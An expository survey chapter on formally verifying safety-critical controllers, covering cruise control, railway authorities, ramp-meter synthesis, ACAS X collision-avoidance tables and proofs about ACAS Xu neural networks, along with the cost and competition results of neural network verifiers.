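A train travelling at 320 km/h that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 7.9 kilometres to stop once it starts braking. If it can accelerate at 0.3 metres per second squared and takes up to one second to react, it could overrun an SB of 7.9 kilometres by about 140 metres, so the formula adds that distance. Wind and friction matter more. If they can push the train's actual acceleration 0.1 above the commanded value, they effectively weaken the brakes and strengthen the engine, and the version of the formula that Platzer and Quesel proved for such disturbances raises SB to about 10 kilometres.

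They also checked that the constraints had not made the system so cautious that no train could move, by proving that a train can reach any point on the track if the radio block controller grants suitable authorities. This property has the form ⟨α⟩φ, so the proof shows that some sequence of decisions gets the train there, but not that the radio block controller will make those decisions.

Platzer and Quesel verified 13 properties in all, six of them without any manual steps. KeYmaera proved one of those six, the main safety theorem, in 153 steps and about four minutes. To test the prover, they also verified two trains together from scratch, which took 38 minutes. That result already followed from the argument about overlapping authorities.

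Movement authorities do not suit freeways, although they would make the proofs just as short. They require a central body that knows of every vehicle on the line and can reserve space for it before it moves, but cars join at onramps and change lanes without notice. Loos and colleagues add that on a highway hundreds of miles long, no car could collect and analyse live data from all the others, so each has to decide based on what is near it.

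Authorities would also require longer gaps between cars. An authority ends behind the vehicle ahead, so the follower must be able to stop before reaching its leader's current position. The cruise control model allows a shorter gap because the leader travels some distance even when it brakes hard. For the two cars at 30 metres per second, the gap would grow from 45 metres to 95. Railways can usually accept that, but a busy freeway would lose about half its capacity.

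### Safe traffic that never moves

The cruise control theorem does not guarantee that traffic moves, since it also holds when every car on the highway has stopped permanently. Similarly, a junction whose lights stay red in both directions satisfies all three of its safety claims. Loos and Platzer leave a proof that cars eventually get across to future work.

Road authorities also want guarantees about traffic flow, such as that there is no gridlock, that queues stay short and that jams dissolve. The usual models for this count the vehicles on each stretch of road, or *link*, and treat them like a fluid. They don't represent individual cars, so a queue can contain 24.85 vehicles. Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016), in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow*, acknowledge that a model of this kind cannot guarantee safety from collisions. A road authority that wanted guarantees about both collisions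 and queues would therefore need two separate proofs, based on different models.

### Computing a ramp meter from its goal

In the work on cars and junctions, people wrote a controller and then verified it. Platzer and Quesel also used the proof to determine one of the controller's settings. In *synthesis*, an engineer specifies only the model and the goal, and an algorithm computes a controller that meets the goal. Engineers call such a controller correct by construction. It needs no separate proof, but they still have to trust the algorithm and the model.

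In 2014, Coogan and Arcak, in *Freeway Traffic Control from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, did this for ramp meters, the signals that control how many vehicles enter a freeway from an onramp. They state the goals in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The most important are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". One of their goals is

`□(x₁ ≥ 75 → ◇(x₁ ≤ 25))`

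where x₁ is the number of vehicles on ramp 1. In words: whenever the queue has 75 vehicles or more, it will at some later time have 25 or fewer. The formula sets no deadline. The order of the operators matters, too. With ◇□ in front, "the link is uncongested" means that from some moment on the link stays uncongested for good, while □◇ means only that it keeps becoming uncongested again.

In the model, time advances in steps of 30 seconds. In each step, the number of vehicles that leave a link is limited by how many want to leave and by how much room there is downstream. The queue can have infinitely many lengths, which is too many for an algorithm that examines states one by one, so Coogan and Arcak reduce them to a finite set:

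1. They divide the queue on ramp 1 into the ranges 0 to 25, 25 to 75 and 75 to 100. The flow equations, which change form when a link fills up, divide the possible traffic conditions further. The result is 18 regions, and each region becomes one state.
2. For each region and each range of metering rates, software computes which regions the traffic could be in after one step. There are often several, because a region contains many exact queue lengths.
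3. Another program translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress towards the goal. For this formula it needs two states.
4. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. One player picks the metering rates, and an imaginary opponent picks which of the possible next regions comes about. A strategy that wins against every opponent meets the goal in the traffic model as well.

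The finished controller is a lookup table that gives a metering rate for the current region and automaton state. This lookup is easy to do at the roadside.

For this goal, the algorithm found a controller for nine of the 18 regions. In a simulation that started with a full ramp of 100 vehicles, the queue shrank and settled just below 25. A controller may still exist for the other nine regions, because a coarse region can make a transition look possible that no actual traffic would make, and the imaginary opponent can choose that transition. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. When Coogan and Arcak required the freeway link to eventually become uncongested and stay that way, the algorithm at first found no controller for any region. They then cut all three links into intervals of 25 vehicles, which gave 1,088 states, and the algorithm found a controller for 414 of them.

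Finer intervals help, but they require more computation because they increase the number of states. A state combines one interval from each link, so with four intervals per link, each additional link multiplies the number of states by four. This growth is exponential. Two links have 16 states, five have 1,024, ten have about a million and twenty have about a trillion.

Coogan and colleagues had to handle thousands of states even for a network of five links and three traffic signals. They divided three of the links into six intervals each and the other two into four, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 4 = 3,456 states. Some of their goals concerned the signals, so each state also had to record which of eight signal settings had been used last, which raised the total to 27,648. Solving the game took a laptop 43 minutes.

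Working out the transitions took only 35 seconds because having more vehicles on one link either always helps or always hinders the flow into another, depending on how the two connect. The software therefore has to calculate only two extreme cases to find where a whole region can go, however many links there are. The researchers have used this shortcut on networks of up to ten links. It reduces the computation needed for each state but not the number of states.

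One goal was for the queues on the three roads leading into the network to eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer. In a simulation with the same arrivals, the computed controller achieved this, but a fixed four-step cycle did not.

The guarantees depend on how much traffic arrives. Coogan and Arcak assume a constant inflow at every ramp, and they note that "forever" may therefore mean until rush hour ends. The model with signals allows the inflow to vary up to a limit but discards arrivals that would overfill a link, so drivers who find no room are not counted in the queue.

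None of these controllers contains a neural network, yet the computation needed to check every state became a problem at about ten links. Size alone does not determine whether a proof is feasible. The cruise control theorem covers a highway of any length because each controller reads data from only one other car, and the people who wrote the proof knew this and could use it.

| System | Property | Main assumptions | Method | Effort |
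|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (Loos and colleagues) | No collisions, for any number of cars and lanes | Straight lanes; accurate data within ε; every car obeys the rules | Proof for two cars, extended to all | 15 cases for two cars; one key formula supplied by hand |
| Junction (Loos and Platzer) | No car in the junction on red; at least one light always red | One car per lane; cars and junction are points; the light knows the car's position and speed | Three proofs, each with its own invariant | 439,861 nodes, 821 by hand |
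| Trains (Platzer and Quesel) | Every train stays within its authority and can reach any point | Authorities do not overlap; known limits on braking, delay and disturbance | Constraints derived from proof attempts, then a proof | 13 properties, six fully automatic; about 4 minutes for the main theorem |
| Ramp meters (Coogan and Arcak) | Long queues shrink; congestion ends | Constant inflow; traffic behaves like a fluid | Synthesis from temporal logic | 18 to 1,088 states |
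| Traffic signals (Coogan and colleagues) | Entry queues eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer; long queues inside the network shrink | Limited inflow; traffic behaves like a fluid | Synthesis from temporal logic | 27,648 states; about 44 minutes |

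## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as neural networks

The core of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed for airliners, is a lookup table like Coogan and Arcak's ramp meter, but much larger. For the drone version, ACAS Xu, engineers trained neural networks to replace the table. Researchers have tried to verify both forms, so this is one of the few cases where we can compare a proof about a table with proofs about networks that do nearly the same job. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner version gives pilots instructions to climb or descend, while the drone version selects turns.

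### A table of scores

Large airliners must already carry an older system, TCAS, which the FAA decided to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS has prevented many collisions since then, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues explain how the successor to TCAS works in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), the longer journal version of their 2015 paper.

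ACAS X is supposed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. These distances define a puck-shaped zone around the aircraft that carries the system, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, has to stay outside it. The system can give the pilot 16 instructions, called *advisories*, ranging from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not do anything, and it has a separate advisory for encounters with several intruders.

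To compute the table, engineers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They gave a near mid-air collision a large penalty and every advisory a small one. An algorithm then calculated the expected total score for each action at every point on a grid of possible encounters. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and picks the action with the highest expected score, subject to some additional rules.

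The designers included the small penalty because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. As they intended, the table sometimes selects a slightly less safe action to reduce the number of alarms.

### Where an advisory is safe

The grid has five dimensions and divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, too many for a direct proof. Jeannin and colleagues therefore first worked out, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which a pilot can safely follow it, and proved the result in KeYmaera X. They then looked at which advisories the table gives in those situations.

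Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, each at 200 metres per second, and that ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second) or more. She has to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until she reaches that rate. If she does only the minimum, then once she is climbing at the required rate, her gain in height after t seconds is

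`v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo)`

where v_lo is the required climb rate, a_lo the required acceleration and v her vertical speed at the start. If she starts in level flight, the second term is 12 metres, which is the height she loses by not climbing at the full rate at once. She is 30 metres higher after about 5.6 seconds. In that time the aircraft come 2.2 kilometres closer, so with the radius of the puck added, the intruder has to be at least 2.4 kilometres away at the start. If she flies level for five seconds before she reacts, the distance grows to 4.4 kilometres.

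Any other response that complies with the advisory takes the aircraft at least as high as the slowest permitted climb, so an intruder that passes safely below that climb also passes safely below all the others. This guarantee doesn't cover an intruder ahead and far above. The advisory sets a minimum climb rate but no maximum, so in the model the pilot could comply and still climb into the intruder.

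The dL model has the same form as the freeway model. In each round, the system keeps its advisory or issues a new one. A new advisory has to pass the test for the safe region, just as a new speed limit had to pass the condition Safe. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no near mid-air collision occurs in any number of rounds. Climb rates, accelerations and the size of the puck are symbols in the proof, so it still applies if the FAA changes their values.

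In the simplest model, an advisory has to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. This requirement is strict for mild advisories. "Do not descend at more than 2,000 feet per minute" guarantees little by itself, but it may be good enough if the system can still issue a stronger advisory in time. The journal version adds safe regions for advisories that the system can correct later, and Jeannin and colleagues report that they found unexpected behaviour in ACAS X by using these regions.

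The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the two aircraft behave. The pilot has to start complying within five seconds, or three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. There is only one intruder, and it climbs or descends at a constant rate throughout the encounter, so the model doesn't cover an intruder whose pilot sees the danger and starts to descend. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee, and Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page about verified aircraft manoeuvres, calls such restrictions on the intruder "severe".

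### Conflicts with the real system

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the advisories that a core component of ACAS X gives. They reported in 2015, after what they called an "initial examination", that in some states the advisory was one they had proved safe, while in others it conflicted with the theorem.

In a conflict, a pilot in the model can follow the advisory and still have a near mid-air collision. The cause may be a fault in the table, some risk the designers accepted to avoid an alarm, or a state from which no advisory would have been safe. The theorem does not show which, so someone who knows the design has to judge each case.

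The 2016 phrase about verifying the "entire" federal system therefore needs qualifying beyond the word "entire". The proof is about the safe regions. The researchers compared only one component of the system with those regions, and it did not pass everywhere, even in a model that takes the sensor readings as given.

Loos, Renshaw and Platzer had an easier starting point for their proof about aircraft because they could choose manoeuvres they were able to prove safe, whereas Jeannin and colleagues had to analyse the FAA's system as it was.

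### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory for it. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to replace the table, and later switched to 45 smaller networks to make lookups faster. Together, these networks need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

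Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the engineers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

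Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Early results suggested that the compression did not make the system less safe. In some cases the networks did better than the table, because their scores change continuously instead of being fixed to grid points.

With the neural networks, the engineers no longer had a list that someone could inspect. Each neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (a number with 91 digits). Each combination that occurs has its own linear formula for the network's output. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, since a wrong advisory could lie anywhere between the tested points.

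### Ten properties

They wrote down ten properties and checked them with their program Reluplex, which searches for an input that violates a property and reports the property as proved if no such input exists. Each property has the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, then the scores satisfy this condition". Property 3 is about an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

`1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 → clear of conflict does not have the lowest score`

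Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder, and ψ is its relative heading, with both angles in radians. Speeds are in feet per second. The intruder is about half a kilometre away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the drone.

Property 8 applies only to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation:

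`0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 → clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score`

The intruder is behind the drone and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction. With so much time left, the drone should either continue its gentle turn or stop turning.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
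| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
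| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
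| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Each of the 171 cases tested one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. Excluding the timeouts, the computation took about ten days.

The violation of property 8 was a real defect, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on the input that Reluplex found. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.

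Nearly every network violated Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst option when a slow intruder is at least 17 kilometres away. This happened because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even though the intruder is far away. The researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. If so, the networks were fine and the property did not express what people wanted. It took a failed proof to show this, even though the property seemed obvious and the networks' five inputs all have a physical meaning.

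Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated rounding error and corrects for it, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

### The same networks in 2026

The run times in the table are now only of historical interest. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, still uses these networks and properties as one of its benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which the organisers applied properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, for a total of 186 cases. Each program had 116 seconds per case. Three of the 13 programs solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation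 in 47.

One of the three, PyRAT, took less than four seconds on all but a handful of cases, not counting start-up time. The organisers' list of run times does not show which case belongs to which property, but the pattern of results fits the original order. If the cases are in that order, PyRAT proved property 6 in about 10 seconds, compared with 50 hours in 2017, and took less than two seconds to settle property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 7 is false, because the network advises a strong turn for some inputs even though the vertical separation is large. PyRAT was faster partly because it ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

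Six of the 47 violations are no cause for concern, because an aircraft has no reason to turn for an intruder that is straight ahead but well above or below it. These six are violations of properties 3 and 4 by the three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Those networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

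The old and new results also seem to differ in one case. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks and proved it for one, while the 2026 list has proofs for two of them. Several programs agree on both proofs, so the 2017 result is probably the wrong one. A rounding error in Reluplex or a counting mistake could explain the difference.

For networks of this size, then, computing time is no longer an obstacle to checking properties of this kind.

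### What a proved property leaves open

Satisfying property 3 does very little to help a network prevent a collision, although the property looks like a safety requirement. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. If the drone started a strong turn immediately, it would move less than 7 metres to the side in that time.

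Property 3 also covers very few inputs. Its region makes up about one part in 40 million of the input space, if the ranges in property 7 are taken as the full range of each input. Volume is a crude measure, since dangerous encounters are a small part of all possible encounters anyway. Katz and colleagues chose the ten properties to check that the networks do not order unnecessary turns, that alerts are consistent within a region, and that the networks do not order strong turns when there is plenty of time. The properties were not meant to cover all dangerous encounters.

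None of the properties covers what happens after an advisory is issued. Once the drone turns, the distance and the angles change. The system may also switch to a different network, because the choice of network depends on the previous advisory and the time left until the loss of vertical separation. A single encounter can therefore involve several of the 45 networks, but each check covers one network at one moment.

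The safe regions for ACAS X are stronger in this respect. Wherever the table's advisory lies in its safe region, the theorem covers the rest of the encounter, because Jeannin and colleagues included the motion of the aircraft when they derived the region. This advantage comes from having a condition on single decisions that implies safety over time, rather than from the table, so a network could be held to the same condition.

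Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches for this reason. They could not use the existing regions directly in Reluplex, because those regions apply to climbs and descents, while the ACAS Xu networks choose turns. Parts of the regions' boundaries are also curved, because the pilot accelerates, and Reluplex accepts only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Researchers later applied the idea to networks that give vertical advisories, using a method called VerSAILLE.

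## What it costs to prove a property of a neural network

Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations for an ACAS Xu network (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10⁸¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet PyRAT settled nearly every ACAS Xu case within seconds, because hardly any of those combinations need to be treated separately. Whether the computation required is an obstacle to verification depends on how far this reduction extends to larger networks.

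### Two cases for each neuron

If we knew whether each ReLU neuron passes on its total or outputs zero, the network would be linear, and we could easily find its largest output over a range of inputs. We would set each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

The difficulty comes from neurons whose total is positive for some of the permitted inputs and negative for others. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce as many as 2ⁿ cases.

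The actual number is often far smaller. The neuron from the braking example, max(0, 53 − d), outputs zero for every distance between 60 and 100 metres, so proving a property about those distances doesn't require a split for that neuron. The narrower the range of inputs, the fewer neurons need a split. Many combinations are also impossible. For example, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can never both be positive.

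### Hard in the worst case

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is such an input, which can be checked by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one in half a century, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

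The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

`1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r))`

The result is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, and 1 in every other case. For a puzzle with c clauses, the results add up to c only if all the clauses are true. Further neurons check that each input is 0 or 1. A program that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach c would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

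This result is about the worst case. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, no verifier can be fast on every network and property. But the networks people train may be much easier to verify than networks that encode 3-SAT problems. Chip designers routinely check their designs, even though that can also require solving 3-SAT.

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, has a benchmark of these puzzles. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each, half of them solvable, and encoded them as networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, four of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition got all 100 right. This is only mildly reassuring, because puzzles of this size are small for programs that specialise in 3-SAT.

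### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

`y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)`

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

Interval bounds require the least computation of any method. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it allows both to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

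Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. This takes two calculations instead of one, and a network with many undecided neurons may need far more.

Linear bounds avoid the split by putting a straight line above each neuron:

`max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2`
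`max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2`

When we add the two lines, x cancels out, so y is at most 1. Intervals failed because they discard the connection between the neurons, which the lines preserve through x.

A verifier can choose among many lower bounds for max(0, x), because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above it. Suppose we want to prove that y is at least −0.5. With slope 1 for the first neuron and slope 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With the same slope for both, the lower bound is 0 and the proof succeeds. A good verifier therefore searches for slopes that give a high enough lower bound.

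Sometimes no slope is good enough. The network

`w = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½)`

rises to ½ at x = ½ and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that w is at most 0.6. The line above the first neuron is (x + 1)/2, and the line below the second is s(x − ½) for some slope s. At x = ½ the second line is zero whatever its slope, so the upper bound on w there is always ¾. But one split at x = 0 is enough. On the left, both neurons output zero. On the right, the first neuron is exactly x, and with s = ½ the bound becomes x − (x − ½) = ½. Two cases were enough, although two undecided neurons could have required four.

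### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that connects them. For the first example, it would look for an x with p + q ≥ 1.5, where p and q are the two neurons' outputs. It might try x = 1, p = 1 and q = 0.5, which satisfies the linear conditions, but q should be max(0, −1), which is 0. Changing q to 0 violates p + q ≥ 1.5, so Reluplex has to repair that in turn. If it has to repair the same neuron too often, it splits that neuron into its two cases. Here both cases are impossible, which proves the property.

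This approach postpones splits until they seem necessary, but makes repairs largely one after another. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, is still built around the simplex algorithm.

Most of the strongest programs today start from linear bounds instead. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN works. It first rewrites the property as a condition F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. For y ≤ 1.5, F could be 1.5 − y. It then proceeds as follows:

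1. It replaces every neuron with straight lines above and below it and combines them into one linear function of the inputs that lies below F everywhere in the box.
2. It finds the smallest value of that function by setting each input to one end of its range. If the value is positive, the property holds in the whole box.
3. If not, it splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation for each. In smaller parts the lines fit more closely, so the bounds improve.

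Computing guaranteed limits layer by layer is called *bound propagation*, and the splitting is called *branch and bound*. The parts do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once. The α in the program's name refers to the slopes it optimises, and the β refers to extra variables that include the condition of each split, such as x ≥ 0, in the bounds.

The program can split either an input's range or a neuron. Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so splitting neurons is usually better for images.

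No single verifier is best at everything. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks, which took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. The property was *local robustness*, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance of a given one. For ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, at least one of the three verifiers that use GPUs solved 2,308 of 2,500 cases, but all three succeeded on only 948. A user with one verifier might easily conclude that a property can't be proved or disproved when another verifier could do so.

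In König's results for photographs, the same three programs together solved 2,364 of 2,500 cases on ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, but the property was false in 2,262 of the solved cases. When a property is false, a search can often find a violating image quickly, without a proof. The cases that need a lot of computation are those where the property is true, or nearly true, but the simple bounds are too loose to show it.

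### Training a network for its verifier

The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network computes its answers. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University demonstrate this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided neurons. This makes the same property harder to prove.

Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on the training images. *Certified training* also computes interval bounds for every permitted change to an image, and reduces the errors those bounds still allow. The resulting network tends to have tighter bounds, so a verifier has less splitting to do.

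Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with a recent version of this method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. In the table, a permitted change of 2/255 means that each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 2. TinyImageNet is another collection of photographs, with 200 categories.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
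|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks certified against pixel changes of up to 8/255 get only 57% right, and the proofs cover little more than a third of the images. An engineer who wants proofs therefore has to accept many more mistakes on unaltered images. For a car's camera, this could easily make the verified network more dangerous than the ordinary one.

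The first two rows also show how computing time can affect the choice of network. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer of its answers robust. If every unanswered case were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. It is unknown which network is more robust, because some of the proofs did not finish. Over all six networks, the verifier ran for the full 1,000 seconds without an answer on 2,994 images, or about five weeks of computing.

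### What the programs could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do. Researchers propose benchmarks made up of networks, properties and time limits, and the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Teams can adjust their verifiers to the benchmarks beforehand, so the results show what experts can achieve, and someone who runs a verifier without adjusting it may do worse.

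*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven programs on 16 regular benchmarks and nine additional ones. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks, while the number of additional benchmarks fell to six. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It solved every case in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The 94% is somewhat inflated because nearly a third of the cases come from one benchmark of very small networks, where it solved every case. Without that benchmark, the share is 91%.

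The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT, which came third, and with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that Kaulen wrote as a baseline. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. A dash means the program solved nothing or did not take part.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
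| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% | – |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 3-SAT puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% | 89% | 65% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 35% | – |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 60% | 17% |
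| Photographs in 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Lattice networks with random properties | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% | – |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83% | – |

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, most of those α,β-CROWN found, but only 544 proofs. Splitting and tighter bounds together therefore matter much more for proving properties than for refuting them.

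These percentages do not measure how often verification would succeed on a property chosen at random. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both photograph benchmarks, removed the cases that its basic method could prove immediately. This made the benchmarks harder, but the team had also trained the networks using that method's bounds, which made them easier to verify. Kaulen chose 60 cases from his six certified networks, deliberately including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

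### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and nearly 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16 and only 123 of the 200 for the transformers.

Part of the explanation is how much the input may vary. VGG-16 classifies photographs, and some of its 18 properties let only one pixel change. The proof treats the other pixels as constants, so few neurons are likely to come close enough to zero to switch. Other properties in the benchmark let every pixel change, so the single-pixel limit cannot be the whole explanation. But each of the 18 covers only small changes to one photograph, so proving them all would establish very little about how the network classifies photographs in general.

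The lattice networks are a clearer example of this. They have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces until the bounds in each are tight. Five programs solved all 32 cases.

The operations a network uses also affect how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply varying quantities by each other and use exponential functions. A verifier can split a ReLU into two exactly linear halves, but these operations are curved, so further splitting only brings the straight lines closer to them. The proposers had already made the two transformers easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers and replacing one of the usual operations with a simpler one. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the permitted change was just 1/255,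 one step on the colour scale.

The network in the drone benchmark has 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the runner-up, proved any of its properties. These properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible positions and motions, rather than tiny neighbourhoods around single points.

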